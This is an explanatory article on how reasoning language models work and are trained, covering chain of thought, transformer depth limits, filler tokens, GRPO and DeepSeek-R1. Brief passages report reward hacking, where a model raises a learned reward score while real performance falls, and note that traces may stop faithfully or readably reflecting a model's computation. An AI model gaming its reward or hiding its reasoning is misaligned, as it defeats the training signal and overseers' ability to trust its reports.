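# Reasoning language models as decision-makers

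## What separates a reasoning model from ordinary next-token generation?

A large language model continues a given text by computing which piece of text is likely to come next, adding one piece, and repeating. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought or trace, before it answers or acts. OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, made this type of model widely known. By late 2026 the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work this way.

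A reasoning model generally generates one token at a time, by the same procedure as any other language model. It differs in its training, the trace it writes before answering, and any checking that someone builds around it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found no obvious difference in structure between chat models and reasoning models, with one exception: a small class of "latent" models that carry out intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of text.

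### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Shipping" might be one token and "628.20" several. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that are set during training and normally stay fixed in use. PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, has 540 billion of them. The context is all the text the model can read while producing its next token: the instructions, the question and everything it has already written.

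A language model generates text in a loop. It uses the context and its parameters to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a small piece of ordinary software picks one. The software can always take the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature often sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. The software adds the chosen token to the context, and the loop repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

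Because the model samples its tokens, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Generation also never erases text, so a reasoning model revises a step by writing more, and the abandoned step stays in the context. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an example in which the model, partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original problem.

### One purchase, answered two ways

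A buyer needs 120 units of a part and has two offers. Offer A costs 5.40 a unit, with 10% off the order and 45 for shipping. Offer B costs 5.00 a unit, plus 60 for shipping.

| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 120 × 5.40 = 648.00 | 120 × 5.00 = 600.00 |
| Discount | −64.80 | none |
| Shipping | 45.00 | 60.00 |
| Total | 628.20 | 660.00 |

Offer A is cheaper by 31.80, although its unit price is higher.

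If the buyer asks a model for a single letter and nothing else, the model gives a direct answer, one with no trace before it. It has to get from the question to the letter in the computation behind one token. The most conspicuous comparison in the question is 5.00 against 5.40, and in ordinary text the lower price usually belongs to the better offer, so "B" may be the more probable token. A strong model may still get a sum this small right without writing anything down, but the context contains no totals to base the choice on.

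With a trace, the model first writes 648, then 583.20, then 628.20, then 660. Each figure becomes part of the context for the next. When the model has to choose a letter, the most recent figures in its context are 628.20 and 660, so "A" is the likely continuation. The model picks a direct answer from P(answer | question) and a reasoned one from P(answer | question, trace). The parameters are the same in both cases, and the only difference is the added text in the context.

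A trace can also lead the model to the wrong choice. If the model omits the discount, Offer A comes to 693 and the remaining steps lead logically to B. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the same kind of omission, in a question about a $40 grocery bill with a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters added the fee and the delivery charge correctly but left out the tip and answered $53. The 540-billion-parameter version included the tip and answered $57, though both sets of steps read equally smoothly.

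### From base model to assistant to reasoning model

Developers usually build a reasoning model in stages. They first train a base model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to make the token that came next in the text more probable. The base model learns to continue documents. Given the two offers, it might well add an Offer C, because lists of offers often have more than two.

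To make an assistant, developers train the base model on examples of requests with good replies, and then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely if they earned reward. Here the reward is a score from a second model, which learns from people's comparisons of replies to predict which ones they prefer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes this as the widely used method before o1-style models arrived. An assistant that reads the two offers will recommend one, and may show some working in its reply.

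A reasoning model's reward comes from what a program can check rather than what people prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these rewards as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning systems of 2024 to 2026. DeepSeek rewarded its first such model, R1-Zero, for a correct final answer and for putting its working and its answer between the right markers, but gave it no instruction on how to reason. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem.

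R1-Zero also shows that the stages are more an industry habit than a requirement, since DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model and skipped the assistant stage. As a result, its traces were hard for people to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then built R1 with extra training on readable examples and human preferences.

*JudgeRLVR* (2026), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, divides a reasoning model's output into a trace, which holds the long and detailed working, and a response, which tends to give the answer with a tidy line of argument. The response is easy to mistake for the reasoning. A buyer who reads "A is cheaper once the discount is counted" is reading an explanation that the model wrote after its working. The order of steps and answer can affect accuracy. When Wei and colleagues tested Google's LaMDA model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word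 problems, it solved 6.5% with direct answers, 14.3% when the steps came before the answer, and 6.1% when they came after it. These results don't show whether a trace truthfully records what settled the choice.

### A prompt, a trained model and an outside program

People use "reasoning" to mean a prompt that asks for steps, a model trained to produce them, or a program outside the model that samples and checks its answers. These can be combined.

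Chain-of-thought prompting needs no training. Wei and colleagues placed eight worked examples before each question, which raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. A later, shorter version just adds "Let's think step by step". In the buyer's case, the prompt would include a line telling the model to work out both totals before choosing. Without that line, the model may go back to answering directly.

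A model trained to reason writes out its reasoning without being asked to, because training has put the tendency into its parameters. Asking it for steps therefore adds little. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that such requests produced only marginal gains on reasoning models and made them take 20 to 80% longer to respond.

An outside program is ordinary software that calls the model, often many times, and processes its outputs. It may take a majority vote or check each proposed answer with a verifier. A verifier is anything that judges an answer, whether a program, a proof checker, a second model or the model itself. A verifier loop is a procedure that proposes an answer, checks it, and then accepts it, revises it or tries again. In the purchase example, a few lines of code that recompute 628.20 and 660 would be a good verifier. An outside program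 can be used with any model, whether or not the model was trained to reason.

The results that accompanied o1 make it possible to tell the effect of the model from the effect of the program. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes these scores on the 2024 AIME, for o1, its preview version and GPT-4o, the company's earlier general-purpose model:

| Model | One sample per problem | Majority vote of 64 samples |
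|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The main text of the same announcement gives GPT-4o's score as 12%. Voting added about 4 points to GPT-4o's score and 9 to o1's, while replacing GPT-4o with o1, at one sample each, added 65. Voting can't explain a gap that wide, but reasoning training may not account for all of it, since the two models may differ in other ways. o1 alone scored 74%. OpenAI reached 93% by generating 1,000 samples per problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function, so that result reflects both o1 and the selection method.

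Voting works because each run reaches its answer through just one of the many traces that sampling could have produced. The overall chance that the model gives answer *a* to question *x* is a sum over possible traces *t*:

P(a | x) = Σ P(t | x) · P(a | x, t)

A vote over 64 runs estimates which answer the model is most likely to produce. If the model leaves out the discount in one run out of five, the vote will almost always still give the right answer, but it will give the wrong one if the model leaves out the discount in four runs out of five.

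Longer traces and extra samples both use test-time compute, the computation a model does when answering a question rather than during training. They are hard to tell apart in commercial products. OpenAI sells a "pro" mode that does more model work on each request and bills for the total tokens. A customer who receives one answer cannot tell from it how much sampling or checking produced it.

### What makes the model a decision-maker

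A decision needs options, payoffs, a choice and consequences. In the purchase, the options are Offer A, Offer B and, strictly speaking, buying nothing. The payoff of each offer is the parts' value to the buyer minus their price. The choice is the letter the model gives as its answer, and the consequences depend on how that answer is used. If software reads "A" and places the order, the buyer pays 628.20, whereas if a person reads the answer and doesn't act on it, the model has only done an arithmetic exercise.

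Models act on the world mostly by writing tokens in an agreed format that names an action. Software carries out the action and returns the result as text in the context. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes reasoning traces that appear between such actions as well as before the first one. A purchasing model could request a quotation and work through the reply before ordering.

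An economic agent, in this sense, is a decision-maker that chooses among options with payoffs, such as a buyer, a seller or a player in a game. The term doesn't imply wants or feelings. Somebody has to state the payoffs, and a reasoning trace can't replace that step. Offer A costs less, but if Offer B arrives a week sooner and a production line is standing idle, saving 31.80 is a poor reason to prefer A, even if the model has worked out the totals carefully.

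A reasoning trace is unlikely to help equally with every part of a decision. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined results from more than 100 papers with their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that asking models to reason in steps gave strong benefits mainly on mathematics and logic, and much smaller ones elsewhere. A trace should therefore help a model add up two invoices, but it may help less in judging whether a supplier will deliver on time.

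### From a prompt to a default setting

The idea of having models write intermediate steps slightly predates the term "chain of thought". *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions earlier "scratchpads", on which models wrote intermediate computations, chiefly for problems about computer programs. Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, and the "step by step" phrase followed in May. OpenAI moved the practice from the prompt into training with o1, which it announced on September 12, 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison suggested viewing the new models as a specialised extension of the "step by step" trick. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and publicly described how it had trained the model.

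As of late 2026, trained reasoning is standard in the leading models, and users can no longer turn it off in several of them. It cannot be disabled in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept a reasoning effort of "none". Google's *Gemini thinking* lists low, medium and high settings for Gemini 4 Argon, but no "off". The hosting company Tinfoil describes reasoning as always on in two Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3.

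The amount of reasoning still varies, and Claude may skip the trace on a simple request. But asking for less reasoning in the prompt doesn't reliably reduce it. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a phrase discouraging Fable 5.2 from thinking did not stop it at medium effort or above. This makes it harder to compare direct and reasoned choices from the same model. For that comparison, researchers need a model whose reasoning can still be turned off, such as the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 or an older release, and the results may not carry over to the models that people now use for their hardest decisions.

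## Why does writing out steps change what a model can compute?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. To produce one token, the model runs the context through the stack once, which is called a forward pass. For each position in the context, each layer gathers information from that position and earlier ones, a step known as attention, and then transforms the result. A layer processes all positions in parallel, but it needs the output of the layer below. A longer question adds positions but not layers, so the model has to compute a direct answer in a roughly fixed number of sequential operations.

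*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts upper bounds on that number for Google's Gemma 3 models by counting simple operations such as additions. At maximum context length, the bound is 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so the bound grows about 2.6 times while the parameter count grows 27 times. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that depth has also grown slowly over the years in models with publicly available parameters. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's frontier models are within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

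Written tokens get around this limit. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the lower layers can't use a result computed at the top. Once the software adds that result to the context as a token, the next pass can use it from the first layer onwards. A trace of a thousand tokens therefore gives the model a thousand passes in sequence. The trace also serves as working memory, because later passes can look up anything in it.

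### Following ten pointers

Twelve boxes each contain a slip that names another box:

A→F, B→H, C→K, D→J, E→L, F→C, G→I, H→E, I→A, J→G, K→B, L→D

Start at A and follow ten slips. Which box comes last?

With a trace, the model writes F, C, K, B, H, E, L, D, J, G, and the last letter is the answer. For each token, it only has to look up the entry for the letter just written, so its layers never have to handle more than one step at a time.

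To answer directly, a model has to do all ten lookups in one pass. It could do one per layer, or it could take a shortcut. In the shortcut, one layer works out where two slips lead from each box, for all boxes at once (A to C, F to K and so on). The next layer combines those into jumps of four, and the next into jumps of eight. A fourth round combines a jump of eight with a jump of two to make ten. A large model can therefore follow ten slips in principle, but its fixed number of layers limits how many rounds it can do, and training may not find the shortcut.

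In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers a similar task, combining a long series of rotations into one, and measured how far they got without writing out steps. A model with two layers kept track for about 8 rotations, one with four layers for about 30, and one with eight layers for about 110.

Many decisions don't have this structure. A model can pick the cheapest of fifty quotations by comparing them all at once, and it can add up a long invoice in parallel too. Restocking a warehouse for ten weeks is closer to the pointers if each week's order depends on the stock left from the previous week's order.

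### One trace is one draw

Recall that the probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over all the traces z that the model could write:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

The probability of a trace is a product with one factor per token, and a forward pass computes each factor. Suppose the model reads each slip correctly 99% of the time and never goes back to fix a mistake. It then writes the correct ten-step trace with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. At 95% per slip, that probability drops to about 60%.

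In ordinary use, the model samples a single z and answers from p(y|x,z) instead of computing the sum, so the decision is only as good as that trace. Suppose that 80% of the model's traces for the buyer in the previous section include the discount on Offer A, and that the model chooses A with probability 99% after those traces and B with probability 99% after the rest. Over all traces, the probability of A is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 79.4%.

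The probability of the final letter is conditional on the trace, so a buyer who checked it would nearly always see 99%, on bad runs as well as good ones. Running the model again would show that the answers disagree. At temperature zero, the model would produce the same trace every time, which would hide the disagreement without guaranteeing that the trace is a good one.

### What the theorems prove

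The complexity class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by logic circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size, in which a single gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that don't write out a reasoning trace inside TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much written steps add to this. Their answer depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n:

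| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with about log n memory, a slightly larger class |
| About n | At least everything that a finite-state machine can |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and changes state by a fixed rule. In the proof, the transformer writes one token per input symbol to record the machine's current state. To write the next token, it needs the state it just wrote and the next input symbol, which attention can fetch. This procedure is much the same as the pointer trace.

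The proof assumes that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, that attention is idealised so each unit averages equally over the positions it selects, and that the network rescales its internal numbers in a slightly modified way. The claim that no direct answer could do the same depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results show that suitable parameters exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, they don't show that training will find them.

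*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes transformers under assumptions closer to real hardware, with a fixed number of bits per number and rounding after every addition. Without written steps, such a transformer can only solve problems in an even smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits can't determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, by writing the value of each gate in turn. Later steps can read each value from the context, so the transformer doesn't have to use its limited layers to recompute it. The theorem allows a different set of parameters for each input length, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every length.

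Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks, one of which was to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. On that task, models that didn't write a trace mostly stayed around 20% accuracy, which is what guessing gives. To test whether traces help only by giving the model more to learn from, they trained other models to predict the intermediate results without writing them into the context. On the three serial tasks, those models always did worse than the ones that wrote their steps, and the gap was largest for shallow networks.

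All of these theorems describe what happens as problems grow, so they can't be used to predict whether a particular model will fail at ten pointers or at ten thousand.

### Dots in place of steps

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested whether a trace helps by adding computation, whatever its wording. They had a model write a row of dots before answering, and it did no better than when it answered directly.

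Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found a task where dots do help. A model with 34 million parameters received a list of short digit strings and had to tell whether any three of them summed to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. With twelve strings, it scored 100% when it had dots between the question and the answer. Without them it scored 66%, close to chance, even after five times as much training. Dots help here because the task splits into independent pieces. At each dot, the model can add up one pair of strings, and in the next layer it can look for a third string that brings the sum to zero.

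Dots add width to a pass but no depth, so a transformer with dots remains inside TC⁰. They would give the model more room to work on the boxes, but they can't record which box it has reached. It was also hard to train the small model to use them. After training on dots alone, it did no better than with direct answers. It also needed examples with the pair sums written out, and examples with sequential steps didn't work in eight of nine runs.

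Larger models have since become able to benefit from filler text without any special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) added dots, counting or the alphabet to questions for two large Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3 rose from 54% to 72%. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition. The paper also reports an earlier result by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

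Filler helps on these tasks even though their steps have an order. Brauer and colleagues looked at the models' internal numbers to see why. With dots, DeepSeek V3 formed the equations' intermediate results in the same order as it did without them, from lower layers to higher, but the work was spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each result appeared internally just before the model wrote it down. The dots seem to make a single pass more reliable, while written steps start new passes. A single pass is still enough for a few equations but wouldn't be for a long enough chain.

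### Traces from the wrong maze

Dots are neutral, but Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models on traces that were wrong. They trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step. In one version of the training data, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so that each example paired a maze's correct path with the search trace from a different maze.

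| Training examples | Correct paths, familiar type of maze | Correct paths, cave-like mazes | Valid traces among correct paths, familiar type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.1% | no trace |
| Path with its own trace | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Path with another maze's trace | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |

The gap was wider with a second type of training maze. The model trained on correct traces solved 56.2% of mazes, and the model trained on shuffled traces solved 89.1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths then raised the correct-trace model's score to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace of the algorithm it had been trained on fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

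It isn't clear why an irrelevant trace helps so much. The sequential work of writing out the path, with a forward pass for each move, doesn't explain the gain, because the path-only model did that work too and scored 10%. The irrelevant trace may give the model extra positions to compute in, as dots do, or it may make training easier, and the experiment doesn't show which. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because accuracy dipped when they shuffled only some of the traces and recovered when they shuffled nearly all of them.

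The experiment shows that a model can solve mazes of this size without a relevant trace, but the same may not hold for every task. The models were also small and trained only on mazes, although fine-tuning a general model with 8 billion parameters gave largely similar results.

### Whether to call it thinking

In *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers argue against calling these traces thinking, or even reasoning. They accept that traces raise accuracy but object to treating a trace as the steps by which the model reached its answer. R1's training ignored the content of the trace, so a faulty trace that ended in the right answer earned full reward. They add that DeepSeek lost some accuracy when it retrained R1-Zero to write more readable traces. They also cite their own experiment, in which people who saw a trace were more likely to accept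 a wrong answer than people who saw the answer alone.

They prefer to treat the trace as a learned addition to the prompt, which can be any text that makes the model more likely to solve the problem than the prompt alone. This text doesn't need to make sense to a person. When R1 writes "aha", they say, the next pass differs from the last only in having one more token in the context, and the model has not realized anything.

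That is right about "aha", but one more token can matter a great deal. In the pointer task, the pass that writes C also differs from the previous pass by one token, F, which is the model's only record of the position it has reached.

He and colleagues prove this point as a theorem. If a finished trace is replaced with anything that doesn't depend on its content, the model can do no better on the task than the best circuit of fixed depth. For the rotation task, which has 60 possible answers, the theoretical limit is chance, or 1.7%. Small transformers that wrote the running result after every rotation got every answer right, in series of up to 128 rotations. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the trace, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%. They also scored at chance when their traces recorded only some of the running results. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the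 answer, models scored 71 to 80% with their own traces and under 2% without them.

The effect also appears in Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model. When it worked on the same problem in words, it got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. With filler, it never exceeded 3%. The low score at eight rotations shows that a full trace doesn't guarantee success.

Their results on ordinary mathematics are harder to interpret. Erasing the trace lowered four reasoning models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition problems and a broader benchmark, but nobody knows the fixed-depth limit for such problems. The models also had to answer immediately after a blanked-out trace, which their training may not have prepared them for. With the first half of its trace kept, Qwen3-32B answered 33% of the problems in one contest correctly, but that half already contained the correct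 answer for 38% of them. Much of the accuracy that remains after a cut may therefore come from copying answers out of the trace.

The two sides contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The maze models show that an irrelevant trace can help, but the rotation models show that some tasks require a relevant one. *State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between them. It argues that the tokens are part of the process that produces the answer but don't faithfully explain the computation, even though people can sometimes read them as logical steps.

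The theorem about erased traces doesn't require the traces to be readable either. A model could write in a private code, with Q for F and Z for C, and still follow the ten pointers from box to box just as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect traces to stay readable mainly because models first learn to imitate human text, and they warn that this may change if developers greatly increase reasoning training.

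## How are models trained to decompose, backtrack and check their work?

The theorems about written steps show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Developers look for them mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't require anyone to show the model which steps to take. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, the program scores the answers, and training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely.

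### One training step

Suppose the purchase problem from the first section is in the training set, with "A" stored as the right answer. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of traces for the problem, each ending in an answer. The group here has four.
2. A program compares each answer with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training software works out how much better or worse each trace did than the rest of its group. This number is the trace's advantage.
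4. The software adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of traces with a positive advantage become more likely, and those of traces with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage of trace i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If one trace in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the correct trace gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

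More generally, if a share p of the group is right, a correct trace gets √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). In a group of 16, a single success gets +3.87 and a single failure gets −3.87, so unusual traces have the largest effect on the training update. If all the traces are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This calculation comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which named the method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The earlier standard method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward from an unfinished trace. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that this is hard for long traces because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written so far. GRPO uses the group's average score instead of a prediction, so developers often run it with far more samples per problem,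 according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

GRPO also limits how much training changes the model. It stops rewarding a change in an output's probability once the change passes a set ratio, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

### The whole trace shares the credit

The program scores only the answer, so every token in a trace gets the same advantage. Suppose the one correct trace also contains a useless conversion of both unit prices to prices per dozen and a false claim that large orders always ship more cheaply. Both passages get an advantage of +1.73. If a wrong trace multiplies 120 by 5.40 correctly but then leaves out the discount, the correct multiplication still gets −0.58.

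Comparing traces within a group sorts out some of this. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, worked out the net push on any feature that a trace may or may not contain. Let n of G traces be correct, and let the feature appear in k⁺ of the correct ones and k⁻ of the wrong ones. The push is proportional to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G−n)

which is the feature's share among correct traces minus its share among wrong ones. If all four traces multiply correctly, that step gets 1 − 1 = 0. Subtracting the discount, which only the correct trace does, gets 1 − 0 = 1. The false remark about shipping also gets 1 if no other trace contains it, and training will discourage it only if it turns up more often in wrong traces elsewhere. A harmless but useless habit that is equally common in both gets no push in either direction.

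Lucky guesses are also a problem, because with two offers, a trace full of nonsense still ends in the correct answer, "A", about half the time. A developer could make lucky guesses much rarer by requiring the total, 628.20, as well as the letter. DeepSeek's training data for R1 included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, which a model can sometimes guess correctly. The data also included 26,000 mathematics problems that asked for numbers, expressions or equations. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check.

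### What training did to R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 traces per problem. It estimates that the training cost about $202,000 in rented computing, excluding the cost of the base model. By the end, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME with one attempt per problem and 86.7% with a majority vote. On the hardest of five levels in a broader mathematics benchmark, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

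The traces grew steadily longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens, although DeepSeek did not reward length. At step 8,200, it doubled the maximum output length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

DeepSeek also counted how often ten words that suggest reflection appeared, among them "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* treats this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. That may be so, but longer traces contain more words of every kind, and the spike came around the time the length limit changed. Writing "wait" also doesn't guarantee that the model then checks its work.

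R1 itself went through more stages. DeepSeek reports the AIME score after each one:

| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% |
| R1 Dev1 | Base model trained on thousands of readable traces | 59.0% |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| R1 Dev3 | Base model trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct traces sampled after the previous stage | 78.1% |
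| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8% |

To make Dev3, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it to predict the next token in good reasoning traces. Dev3 scored as well as R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning was needed to produce those traces, but a model can learn the habits in them through ordinary next-token training.

To make the readable examples for Dev1, DeepSeek sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, another DeepSeek model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. R1-Zero mostly wrote "we" or used no first-person pronoun, whereas R1 often writes "I" because of a product decision. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust R1 more than they should, and that it mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering rather than human-like intelligence.

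DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because, over long training, a model learns to raise its score without getting better at the task, which is known as reward hacking. It did use them for general requests, where no program can grade the reply, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. In one of DeepSeek's tests, the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

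### Four habits that predict improvement

The same training does much more for some models than for others. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, traced the difference to four habits, which the purchase problem can illustrate:

| Habit | Meaning | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal setting | Breaking the problem into steps | "First find each total, then compare them." |
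| Verification | Checking a result | "648 minus 64.80 is 583.20, so that's right." |
| Backtracking | Dropping an approach that has failed | "693 leaves out the discount. Go back." |
| Backward chaining | Working from the goal to the starting point | "For B to win, A's goods would have to cost over 615 after the discount." |

Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, received the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models had similarly low scores at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen had shown all four habits more often than Llama.

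Qwen and Llama may differ in more than these habits, so Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits. They then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. Llama matched or overtook Qwen when the traces included backtracking, but stayed at about 30 to 35% when they were empty or contained placeholder text of the same length. Traces that displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

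The placeholder text rules out extra tokens as the explanation here, unlike in the maze experiments. Llama needed examples of searching and checking, but the examples did not have to be successful.

When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification but reduced the other two. That may be particular to Countdown, where a player can get far by trying combinations and rejecting those that miss the target. A task such as planning a year's purchases might favour subgoals. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried combinations until one worked. Counting words that signal checking would therefore have missed some of the checking.

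Models can also learn these habits from ordinary text. Gandhi and colleagues found few examples of backtracking and verification in two large collections of mathematical web pages. They selected documents that contained the four habits, had a model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of this text. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning, while a version trained on mathematical text in which the habits were rare improved little.

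### New ability or easier access to old ability?

Gandhi and colleagues explain their result by noting that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that already appears in successful traces. This raises the question of whether the training creates any ability.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

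1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is over 99%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@128 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. Trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The researchers also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained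 model's traces, and concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

The formula for the advantage suggests why. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 traces contain a success, and the rest produce no signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model learns nothing from the problems that most need a new way of reasoning.

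Other results support Yue and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains in mathematics from training on a single problem, which could hardly have taught the model much mathematics. In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that after training, models stopped producing any verified solution to more problems than they newly solved. DeepSeek gives a similar account. It acknowledges that its base model had been trained on many reasoning traces, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that this let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

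#### Objections to the measure

With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning trace and the answer were correct. On that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

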